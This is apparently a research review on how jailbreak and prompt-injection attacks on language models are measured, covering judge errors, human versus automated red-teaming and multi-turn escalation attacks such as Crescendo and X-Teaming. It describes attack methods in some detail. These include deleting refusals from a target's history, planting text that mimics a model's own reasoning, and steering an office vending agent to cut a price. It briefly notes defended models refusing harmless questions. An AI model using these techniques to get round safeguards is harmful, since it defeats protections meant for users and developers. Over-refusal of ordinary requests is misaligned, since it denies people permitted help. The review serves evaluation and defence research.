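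Comparisons between categories are doubtful even if every request is harmful, because researchers have no established way to match their difficulty. A model may seem more vulnerable to fraud than to hate speech only because the fraud requests on the list are easier. Duplicates also distort the rate, because an attack that works on a repeated request is counted as succeeding several times. Chao and colleagues used only 50 requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues had published with GCG, because the full set repeats many of them.

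### How a judge's errors change the rate

Chao and colleagues also tested six possible judges on 100 prompts and replies, using the majority vote of three experts as the correct answer. A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge labels a jailbreak, and a false negative is a real jailbreak that it misses.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | False negative rate | Measured rate if the true rate is 10% |
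|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% | 11% |
| List of refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% | 29% |
| Small trained classifier (BERT) | 66% | 4% | 74% | 6% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% | 17% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% | 12% |

The last column follows from a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for a single reply per request:

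expected rate = (1 − false negative rate) × α + false positive rate × (1 − α).

With GPT-4 as the judge and a true rate of 10 per cent, the measured rate is 0.93 × 0.10 + 0.16 × 0.90 = 0.237, or about 24 per cent. GPT-4 correctly flags 93 per cent of real jailbreaks and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failed attempts. Because failed attempts are nine times as common, its false positives outnumber the jailbreaks it finds by about three to two.

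Llama Guard's 12 per cent is close to the true rate only because its errors nearly cancel out. It misses almost half of the jailbreaks and wrongly counts a slightly larger number of failed attempts as successes. If the true rate were 50 per cent, GPT-4 would give a rate of just over 54 per cent and Llama Guard only 30.

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they wanted few false positives and a judge that anyone could run. They describe its false positive rate as the lowest of the six judges, although the BERT classifier's was lower. The differences come from very few replies. The published rates fit a sample of 43 jailbreaks and 57 failed attempts, with GPT-4 wrongly counting nine of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and Llama Guard four.

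A judge can also make different errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true attack success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. But the judge has a false positive rate of 16 per cent and a false negative rate of 24 per cent on the first model, compared with 30 and 10 per cent on the second, so the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent.

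Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, it scored 64 per cent on Haiku and 36 per cent on Sonnet.

Some recent papers check their judges and report the results. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students labelled 300 conversations, and the best of three judges had a false positive rate of about 12 per cent and a false negative rate of about 15 per cent. The paper puts the resulting error in its success rates at about 2.5 percentage points either way. By the formula above, the error is that small only if the true rate is between about 35 and 54 per cent. A true rate of 5 per cent would be measured as about 16 per cent, so the same judge would give a much less accurate success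 rate for a well-defended model.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance, with four judges from earlier work doing only slightly better than chance on average. Its researchers ran five attacks, including PAIR and GCG, on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 replies. The paper gives three reasons for the poor results: attacks can distort the replies, models differ in style, and some subjects are harder to judge than others.

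But the sample was unusually difficult, because people labelled only the replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most of the replies in an ordinary test. The four judges were evidently poor at telling real jailbreaks from convincing false alarms, but they wouldn't necessarily be wrong about half of all replies. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, which would mean the first judge was wrong about 78 per cent of the replies it flagged. The paper prints the percentages beside these counts the other way round, but the counts fit its statement that the most harmless rating was the most common.

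Repeating a test doesn't reveal this kind of error, because a judge that makes the same mistakes every time gives steady results. *LatentBreak* (2025) calls the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark reliable because the success rates it gave changed little over three runs, while those from a GPT-4 judge varied more. But the same classifier is one of the four that did little better than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

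### Searches that stop at the first accepted reply

PAIR and TAP keep sending prompts until the judge accepts a reply. Each failed attempt therefore gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, and the first mistake ends the search as a supposed success. If the judge wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of failed attempts and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on a share

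1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

of the requests after *n* attempts at each. With *f* = 1 per cent and *n* = 90, this is about 60 per cent.

The false positive rates in the table are too high for this calculation. With a rate of 7 per cent, Llama Guard would have wrongly accepted at least one of 90 failed attempts for almost every request. But when Chao and colleagues used it to judge PAIR's attack on Claude 2.1, it accepted none of up to 9,000 replies. Llama Guard seems to recognise flat refusals fairly reliably, so most of its errors must come from replies that engage with the request but don't fulfil it. A search for replies that the judge accepts will probably produce more such replies.

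The problem should be greatest for attacks that make the most attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* singles out Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 versions of a request with randomly changed characters and keeps the reply that a judge considers most likely to be harmful. The paper classifies PAIR as not using the judge's feedback, although PAIR's attacker model receives each verdict.

The paper proposes multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted replies that are real jailbreaks. In the example with a true rate of 10 per cent, GPT-4's precision is 39 per cent, and the correction lowers the measured rate from 23.7 to 9.3 per cent. This removes the false positives, but it can't add back the jailbreaks that the judge missed. With Llama Guard and a true rate of 50 per cent, the correction lowers the measured rate from 30 to 26.5 per cent, which is further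 from the true rate.

People can also check the replies afterwards, as Mehrotra and colleagues did. But a search stops once the automated judge scores a reply as a success, even wrongly, so TAP's 74 per cent on GPT-4 by human judgement may understate what it could have achieved with a better automated judge.

Mehrotra and colleagues put their GPT-4 judge's false positive rate at 13 per cent and its false negative rate at zero. The false negative rate can't be zero for every target. On GPT-3.5, people counted PAIR as successful on 68 per cent of the requests and the judge on only 56 per cent, so the judge must have missed some responses that people counted as jailbreaks.

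### Two results for PAIR on GPT-4

PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 48 per cent of requests in its own paper and on 60 per cent in the TAP paper. The two tests differed in at least five ways.

| | PAIR paper | TAP paper |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 from JailbreakBench | 50 from AdvBench |
| Judge | Llama Guard | GPT-4 |
| Attacker model | Mixtral | Vicuna-13B |
| Version of GPT-4 | 0125-preview | 0613 |
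| Most queries per request | 90 | apparently 60 |

Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of chance in the attacker's output and changes to the models over time. The choice of requests may matter more. In an appendix, Chao and colleagues report 62 per cent for PAIR on GPT-4 with the 50 AdvBench requests and Vicuna as the attacker, almost the same as the TAP paper's result. Vicuna was a weaker attacker than Mixtral in another of their tests, so the change of attacker probably doesn't explain the higher rate. A different judge may explain part of it, but they don't say there which one they used.

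The two papers also use the name "GPT-4" for different models. Chao and colleagues attacked the 0125-preview version, which they call GPT-4 Turbo when they use it as a judge. The closest match in the TAP paper is an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo, on which PAIR scored 44 per cent, slightly lower than in PAIR's own paper.

### What public benchmarks standardise

Public benchmarks such as HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, all from 2024, can remove some of these differences. HarmBench has a test set of 400 requests sorted by subject and type, a trained judge based on Llama-2-13B, and a fixed length for the target's replies. JailbreakBench has 100 requests and a standard prompt for the judge, and it distinguishes between black-box, white-box and transfer attacks. StrongREJECT has a trained judge that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, so researchers who want a yes-or-no verdict still have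 to choose a cut-off. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 0.5.

HarmBench fixes the reply length because its creators, Mazeika and colleagues, found that measured success fell as replies got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues find this suspicious, since adding text to the end of a harmful reply shouldn't normally make it harmless. They think the judge may make different errors on long replies. If so, a fixed length makes the tests more alike without making the judge more accurate. They argue that even when the requests, settings and judge are identical, a comparison can mislead if the judge's error rates differ between models or attacks.

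### Whether the answers are any use

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give an answer that is wrong or too vague to use. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a request for persuasive scripts for calling voters. Llama 3 answered with a template so generic that they thought calling it persuasive was a stretch. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on if the criteria require a useful answer or only a willingness to comply.

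In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labelers counted a reply as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would not work. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model refuses, but it overstates how much help an attacker gets.

The same paper cites work by Mei and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, who found that many supposed jailbreaks contained instructions that were invented or useless in practice. Judges paid more attention to malicious-sounding language than to harmful knowledge. It also cites Panfilov and colleagues, who describe models that give deceptive answers that only sound harmful. The baking chatbot, for example, might give a lemon-cake recipe with salt in place of sugar, and a judge that knew nothing about baking would accept it.

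Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that nonsense suffixes are more likely to confuse a model into inventing an answer. If so, judges that accept invented answers would overstate the success of GCG and similar attacks, which use these suffixes, more than that of attacks with readable prompts.

Chao and colleagues and Mehrotra and colleagues both limited the target's replies to 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words. A lemon-cake recipe cut off at that length might list the ingredients but not the oven temperature. Their success rates therefore measure how often a model began a harmful answer, not how often it would have completed one that worked.

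## Do automated attacks succeed more often than human red-teamers?

In an early comparison, automated attacks succeeded far more often than human-written ones. Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with ten of the most popular templates from JailbreakChat, the site where volunteers voted on each other's jailbreaks. On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 48 per cent of the 100 requests, and the average template on 3 per cent. PAIR also did better on GPT-3.5 (51 per cent against 20), Gemini Pro (73 against 17) and Vicuna (88 against 56). The templates never worked on Llama-2 or Claude.

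Chao and colleagues call this "not necessarily a fair comparison", partly because they picked the templates that worked best, which favours the human side. But the scoring favours PAIR. It could send up to 90 prompts written for each request and needed only one to succeed, whereas each template got one try per request and the results were averaged over the ten templates. On GPT-4, the templates averaged 3 per cent, or about 30 successes in total, so together they broke at most about 30 of the 100 requests, still well below PAIR's 48. On GPT-3.5, they had about 200 successes, so someone who tried all ten on every request might have matched PAIR.

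The templates had also been public for months, which gave developers time to train their models to refuse them. A human red-teamer would read the refusal and try something else, as PAIR does. The comparison therefore shows that an attacker that adapts to refusals beats a list of old prompts, but it provides little evidence of how well a human who adapts would do.

### Experts with half an hour and several turns

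Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested human attackers at the AI data company Scale AI. The attackers tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench out of versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different defence. One defence, RR, disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful text. Another, LAT, trains the model against deliberate disturbances of its internal states. A third, DERTA, trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful reply.

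| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) |

The combined figure counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded. The six included AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and GCG, but not TAP. Although two of the six were white-box methods, their combined success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points lower than that of human red-teamers on every defence.

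The human testers were skilled, and most had tested at least three leading language models before release. At least six of them worked on each defence. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and did not see the others' attempts. If the first tester got only part of an answer, a second started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third could try. Successful jailbreaks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

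The testers could also talk to the model for as many turns as they liked, whereas all six automated attacks had to succeed with one prompt. Of the successful human jailbreaks, 91.6 per cent took more than one turn. Someone who wanted the lemon-cake recipe could ask about sponges, then flavourings, then quantities. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of using human attackers from the effect of allowing several turns. Li and colleagues suggest restricting people to one turn in a future test. Testing an automated attacker that can use several turns would also help.

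The automated attacks were also at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues ran them with default settings, while the human testers adapted their attacks to each defence. In a survey afterwards, several testers wrote that RR seemed to react to particular words, so they chose their wording accordingly. Others noticed that a tactic that worked well on one defence hardly worked on the next.

The judging slightly favoured the automated attacks. For both groups, an attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both approved it. GPT-4o was sometimes too strict on conversations that reviewers had already approved, and it rejected about 12 per cent of the human jailbreaks of RR. Without the GPT-4o check, the human success rate on RR would have been about 58 per cent. On the automated attacks, GPT-4o accepted too many partial or irrelevant answers, which the human reviewers then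 removed.

Li and colleagues also tested human attacks on CYGNET, a commercial defence whose developers had reported that every automated attack in the comparison failed. People succeeded on 70.4 per cent of the requests. They broke CYGNET more often than RR, even though CYGNET had looked stronger in automated tests. The exact gap is uncertain because the two sets of tests may have used different system prompts, but the failure of the automated attacks clearly did not mean that people would fail too.

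All of these defences and attacks date from 2024 or earlier. Li and colleagues warn that their results are not a one-to-one comparison, and note that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks.

### Volunteers with and without scripts

A larger study found the opposite. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a free website run by the security company Dreadnode. Between February 2024 and March 2025, these users attempted 30 challenges, many of which asked them to make a chatbot reveal a secret string. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. Dreadnode builds automated red-teaming tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

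These rates count each pair of user and challenge once, so a user who solves a challenge on the 500th attempt counts as one success. Only 1.97 per cent of individual attempts succeeded. The website checks each solution automatically, so the results aren't affected by the errors a judge model can make when deciding whether a reply is harmful.

Mulla and colleagues had no direct record of who had used a script, so they inferred it from behaviour. They divided each user's activity on a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. Simple rules settled the clearest cases:

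- A session with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated.
- A session with ten requests or fewer counted as manual.

A classifier trained on these cases then flagged other sessions that might be automated, using features such as the number of requests, the regularity of their timing and the spread of internet addresses. Two language models reviewed the flagged sessions, and a session was labelled automated if either model classified it that way. In total, 868 of 19,823 sessions got that label. Mulla and colleagues accept that some of these sessions probably came from people who typed at a regular pace.

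A user-challenge pair counted as automated if the user ran even one automated session on that challenge. Only 347 of roughly 6,600 pairs met this condition. In 187 of them, the user also worked by hand, and 63.1 per cent of these succeeded. The other 160 used automation alone, and 76.9 per cent succeeded.

Part of automation's advantage comes from how sessions were classified. Someone who makes three attempts and loses interest counts as a manual failure, while a session of more than 1,000 requests counts as automated regardless of who wrote them. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so automation would look much more successful even if its prompts were no better than a person's.

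The users also chose their own methods. Those who wrote scripts were probably more skilled and determined than the average user, and might have solved more challenges by hand too. Many users hardly tried. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41 per cent never solved a challenge. A fair test would randomly assign people to work with or without a script.

Self-selection can also lower automation's overall success rate. People have little reason to write a script for a challenge they can solve in two minutes, so they tend to automate the harder ones. Comparing the two groups within each challenge removes some of this bias, and the automated group still had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. But on most challenges that group had fewer than 20 members, and the comparison doesn't correct for their skill or persistence.

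When manual approaches succeeded, they were usually quicker. The median solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues describe this as 5.2 times faster, although their medians give a factor of nearly eight. The difference doesn't show that people work faster on the same problem, because the quick manual solutions come disproportionately from easy challenges. The recorded times also ran from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including breaks, so if someone typed prompts for an hour before switching to a script, that hour apparently counted as automated time.

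### An evolutionary search against a crowd

Nasr and colleagues gave some of the same problems to contest participants and an evolutionary search program, which makes their 2025 comparison more direct. The search was one of several attacks that the researchers adapted to published defences.

Like Rainbow Teaming, the search stores its best candidates in a grid, here sorted by length and diversity. It also keeps several separate populations. Each round has three steps:

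1. The program picks some earlier attempts, including both strong and random ones.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads them, along with their scores and the target's responses, and writes eight new candidates.
3. The program tries the candidates on the defended system, scores them and updates the grid.

A limit of 800 queries allows about 100 rounds. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler evolutionary algorithm with a single population. It did somewhat worse in a few settings, and they doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much.

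The 12 defences they tested fall into four groups. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter what the model reads, and some rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Evolutionary search | 99% |
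| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted material | Evolutionary search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a system prompt optimised to prevent harmful replies | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions hidden in data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
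| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent to resist prompt injection | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
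| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | Evolutionary search | 89% |

For defences that can work with several models, the table gives the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro if Nasr and colleagues tested it. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, usually against a fixed set of known attacks or against optimisers not adapted to the defence. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no information about the defence and 95 per cent of the time with information about how it worked.

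The human contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI agent works with simulated tools such as a chat service, a travel-booking system or office software. Participants wrote prompt injections for the agent to encounter as it worked, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. The two defences on the list that mainly target jailbreaks, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested only against automated attacks.

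Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use as it ran, but they did not know which model they faced or that a defence might be running. The prizes rewarded short attacks as well as successful ones. Against the filters, the evolutionary search had information that people lacked, because Nasr and colleagues gave it each filter's verdict and confidence score.

People and the search both attacked 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The search succeeded on 20 of the 29 (69 per cent) within its 800 queries. As a group, people also needed fewer queries to reach a given success rate.

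The group result depends heavily on the size of the group, because many people with a small chance each will almost always produce at least one success. A company worried about attacks from the whole internet has good reason to count this way, but the figure is a poor guide to what an individual tester would find. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

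The search ran only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs and expect several independent runs to help significantly. If chance alone decided which scenarios the search solved, a second run would raise the combined success rate from 69 to about 90 per cent. Some scenarios are harder than others, so the real gain would be smaller. More queries per run would probably help less, because most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

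Results also depend on the target model. In the wider tests without a defence, the search broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every case, with a median of 13 queries, but GPT-5 Mini in only 75 per cent of cases, with a median of 58. A different mix of models would presumably change the 69 per cent figure.

The human results look far weaker when counted per submission. Nasr and colleagues list 30 combinations of model and defence from the contest, and in 23 of them fewer than 10 per cent of submissions succeeded. No GPT-5 model had a rate above 2.4 per cent. Three combinations have a rate of 0.0 per cent, perhaps because successes were rare enough to round to zero, or because a stricter rule also required the agent to finish its user's task.

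These rates are an unreliable measure of how hard the scenarios were, because they also depend on how often people resubmitted the same or similar texts. In 17 of the 30 combinations, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it, sometimes by a wide margin. With Spotlighting, for example, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8 to 43.7 per cent. The defence probably did not help the attackers. People who had already found a working text could reuse it, and the prize for brevity encouraged them to keep submitting shorter versions. Others may have sent the same failing text repeatedly.

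### A trained attacker on contest scenarios

The newest head-to-head result favours automation. It uses scenarios from a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the contest with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They had to plant text that made an agent do something harmful, and in nearly all scenarios the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign of it.

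Participants broke every model at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, as in the study by Ganguli and colleagues.

Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from this contest, removed the human-written attacks and had AI models write new ones to attack GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human average when it wrote a single attack without first testing it on the target, and better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained as an attacker for this work, did better still and substantially outperformed the human participants, even though its training had not included these scenarios.

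This is good evidence that a trained attacker can beat the average contestant at writing prompt injections. It is weaker evidence that GPT-Red beats the best contestants, because an average over hundreds of participants includes many beginners. The comparison may also favour GPT-Red if the human average counts every attempt, as the contest's published rates do. A person who fails with nine drafts and succeeds with the tenth would then have a success rate of 10 per cent, whereas GPT-Red can test drafts on the target and submit only the final version.

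GPT-Red also had more preparation, because OpenAI had trained it against models of the same GPT-5 series, whereas the contestants faced models under false names. Wallace and colleagues say their result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it has not tried.

### Why the results disagree

A human success rate can describe a beginner, a professional or a crowd. Li and colleagues employed experienced testers and had up to three of them try each request, while most of Crucible's users were casual visitors. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the crowd beat the automated search easily, the best individual beat it narrowly, and two other dedicated participants lost to it.

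The automated attacks vary just as much between studies. Li and colleagues used methods from 2023 and earlier with their standard settings. A year later, Nasr and colleagues used a much stronger attacker model, adapted it to each defence and came close to the best individual human. In 2026, GPT-Red outperformed the average contestant. Stronger attacker models have surely helped, but the tasks, the targets and the human opponents also changed, so we can't tell from these studies how much of the shift in results comes from better attackers.

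Even when everything else is equal, which attacker does better can depend on whether the budget limits prompts or time. Suppose an expert gets the baking chatbot to answer 60 per cent of recipe requests and spends 15 minutes and 20 prompts on each. A program gets it to answer 50 per cent and spends one minute and 200 prompts on each. With a limit of 20 prompts per request, the expert will almost certainly do better. In an hour, though, the expert gets two or three recipes and the program gets 30. The prompt limit matters if the developer suspends accounts that trigger too many refusals. The hourly figure matters more to a developer testing its own model, since it can send as many prompts as it can pay for.

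The same data can give very different success rates depending on what is counted. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could try an attack privately and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 per cent of the attempts, but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submissions. Counted by model, the success rate was 100 per cent, because all 13 models failed at least once. Comparing each of these rates with PAIR's 48 per cent, which is a share of requests, could lead to a different conclusion. As Chouldechova and colleagues argue, two rates are worth comparing only if they estimate comparable quantities.

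The abilities an attacker needs depend on the task. A script can detect whether a secret string has leaked, so it can run for hours without a person checking its results. A jailbreak succeeds only if the reply has the right content, so an automated search depends on how accurately its judge scores replies. In a prompt injection, the attacker has to fit a believable instruction into a particular email or web page. GPT-Red outperformed humans at prompt injection, while humans did much better than automated attacks at jailbreaks in Li and colleagues' study. Neither of the two newest comparisons tests jailbreaks, so the best direct evidence on jailbreaks is from 2024 and concerns defences on a small model.

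That lead may also come partly from the number of turns. Li and colleagues let people hold a conversation but gave the automated attacks only one message. In the contest scenarios that GPT-Red attacked, both sides had to plant their text in advance and could not reply to the agent, and people did comparatively worse. This fits the idea that conversation was a large part of their advantage in 2024, although GPT-Red is also a far stronger attacker than PAIR.

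### What each side finds

Success rates don't show whether people and programs find the same weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues' 29 scenarios give a partial answer, since the crowd broke all of them and the automated search broke all but nine. Automated attacks may succeed where people fail when there are fewer human testers. On the DERTA defence, Li and colleagues' testers failed on about 29 of the 240 requests, and the automated attacks may have succeeded on some of those.

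Automation is especially useful when success depends on finding one detail among many possibilities. Mulla and colleagues describe a challenge in which a chatbot guarded a hidden table in a database. One automated session tried hundreds of small changes to the wording and format of a query and got the table on attempt 614, long after a person would probably have given up. In another challenge, a user got the secret in 12 attempts by turning the request into a guessing game, an approach that small edits would be unlikely to produce.

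People can also notice problems that the test's designers did not ask about. The testers in Li and colleagues' study complained that some of the defended models refused harmless questions or became useless after one suspicious word, behaviour that would count as good security if measured only by attack success rate. The automated attacks also had more difficulty than people with requests for harassment and bullying. However, a lack of subject knowledge limited the testers. They struggled in the usual 30 minutes to recover specialised biology that a defence had tried to remove from the model, and Li and colleagues had to lift the time limit. Even then, the testers succeeded less often than against any of the ordinary defences, although more often than the automated attacks.

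Researchers often conclude from such examples that people invent new kinds of attack and programs try variations. Chouldechova and colleagues, for instance, write that manual red-teaming remains critical for discovering new attacks. They also cite Anthropic's view that manual red-teaming can be a first step towards automated tests, which then measure how common a problem is.

GPT-Red is a partial exception to this division of labour. During training, it developed an attack in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. Other researchers discovered the same technique at about the same time. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. They gave it a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals, including changing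 the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It achieved all three and found the wording and the strategy without human help, although people had chosen the target, set the goals and built the simulation.

If people and programs find different weaknesses, combining them should work better than using either alone. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people look for promising ideas and let programs explore the variations. Their data don't directly support this, since mixed approaches on Crucible did worse than pure automation. But many users may have turned to a script only after failing by hand, which would have left the mixed group with harder problems. None of these studies compared people, programs and the two together on the same requests with equal budgets.

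Developers continue to pay for human attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its prompt-injection contest several times between early 2026 and August. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) reports that the company launched a larger one in October, with $300,000 in prizes. New scenarios make the results more useful than those from a fixed set of old prompts. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the 2025 contest on the newer GPT-5.6, none worked.

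Finding people for such contests may become harder. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that skilled participants in 2024 could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. The top performer on the company's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Models have since become much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than persuading a chatbot. Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, although he thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could still become fairly competent without years of experience.

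## Do automated attacks do better when they can hold a conversation?

Automated attacks often do better when they can hold a conversation, but a conversation also gives the attacker more chances, and few experiments separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra chances.

PAIR and TAP refine a single prompt and start a new conversation with the target for each attempt. In a multi-turn attack, the earlier messages and answers stay in the target's context, so its reply at turn *t* depends on all of them:

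*R*<sub>t</sub> ∼ *q*<sub>T</sub>(*P*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *P*<sub>t−1</sub>, *R*<sub>t−1</sub>, *P*<sub>t</sub>).

The attacker can therefore build on a partial answer. If the baking chatbot has already described a sponge, the attacker can ask for slightly more detail in the next message. The drawback is that refusals also stay in the context unless the attacker can delete them.

### Why gradual escalation works

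Suppose a filter gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. A direct request for the lemon-cake recipe scores 0.9. An attacker who spreads the request over six messages, each scoring 0.2, can get the recipe without triggering the filter. The last message might not mention cake, because it can refer to something the chatbot wrote.

A model's own refusals can have the same weakness. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced an attack called Crescendo, which starts with a harmless question and escalates in small steps. To study why it works, they tried to get Llama-2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They sent three messages: a broad question about the subject, a narrower one, and a final request that referred to the word only by a pronoun. They measured the probability that the model would begin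 its reply with "Sure", which they treated as compliance, or "I", which they treated as refusal.

| Messages sent | Probability of complying with the last one |
|---|---|
| Narrow question only | 36.2% |
| Broad question, narrow question | 99.99% |
| Narrow question, final request | 17.3% |
| Broad question, narrow question, final request | 99.9% |
| The same three, but with the word named in the final request | Under 1% |

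The third and fourth rows have the same final request, so the difference must come from the context. The last row shows that a helpful context isn't enough if the message itself contains the forbidden word. This is clear evidence of how escalation can work, but it covers only one model, one task and the first word of the reply.

### Crescendo

The Microsoft researchers first ran Crescendo by hand, then automated it in a program called Crescendomation, with GPT-4 as the attacker. Each round works as follows:

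1. The attacker model reads the goal, some example attacks, its earlier questions and summaries of the replies, and writes the next message.
2. The target replies with the conversation so far in its context.
3. If the reply is a refusal, the program deletes the exchange from the target's history but keeps a record of it for the attacker. It can do this up to ten times.
4. Otherwise, a judge model scores the reply, a second judge checks the first one's reasoning, and the attacker receives the result.

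The third step leaves the target's answers in its context but removes its refusals. This gives the program the advantages of both a conversation and a fresh start, and the attacker can try again from the same point after each deletion.

Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendomation with four other attacks on 50 requests, running most of the attacks ten times per request. On GPT-4, 56.2 per cent of Crescendomation's runs succeeded, compared with 40.0 per cent of PAIR's. On Gemini Pro, which like GPT-4 is now obsolete, the figures were 82.6 and 33.0 per cent. Crescendomation succeeded at least once in ten runs for 98 per cent of the requests on GPT-4, compared with 76 per cent for PAIR.

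The paper describes Crescendomation's lead on GPT-4 as 29 to 61 per cent, but these figures express each gap as a share of Crescendomation's success rate. Its lead over PAIR was 16 percentage points. The scoring may also have helped Crescendomation, because its runs counted as successes if any reply succeeded, while PAIR apparently submitted one of its top-scoring prompts per run.

### X-Teaming

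In *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a planner model writes several attack plans for each request before the conversation starts. Each plan has a persona, a setting and a sequence of steps from a neutral subject to the goal. An attacker model follows one plan at a time, and a verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score falls, another model writes a critique of the attacker's last message and revises it. If a plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it.

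On HarmBench, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3 per cent of requests to GPT-4o, 87.4 per cent to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 98.1 per cent to DeepSeek V3. It reached 67.9 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2 per cent on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Successful conversations took about four turns.

The Claude results required a larger budget. The standard setting was 10 plans of up to seven turns, or 70 messages per request before any revisions. For the two Claude models, Rahman and colleagues allowed 50 plans of up to ten turns, or 500 messages.

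Their comparison with earlier attacks only partly supports the idea that conversation helps. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, scored 50 per cent, while PAIR, a single-turn one, scored 3 per cent. But on GPT-4o, Crescendo scored 46 per cent and PAIR 39, while CodeAttack, also single-turn, reached 70.5. Chain of Attack, another multi-turn method, scored only 17.5 per cent on GPT-4o, so holding a conversation doesn't make up for a weak strategy.

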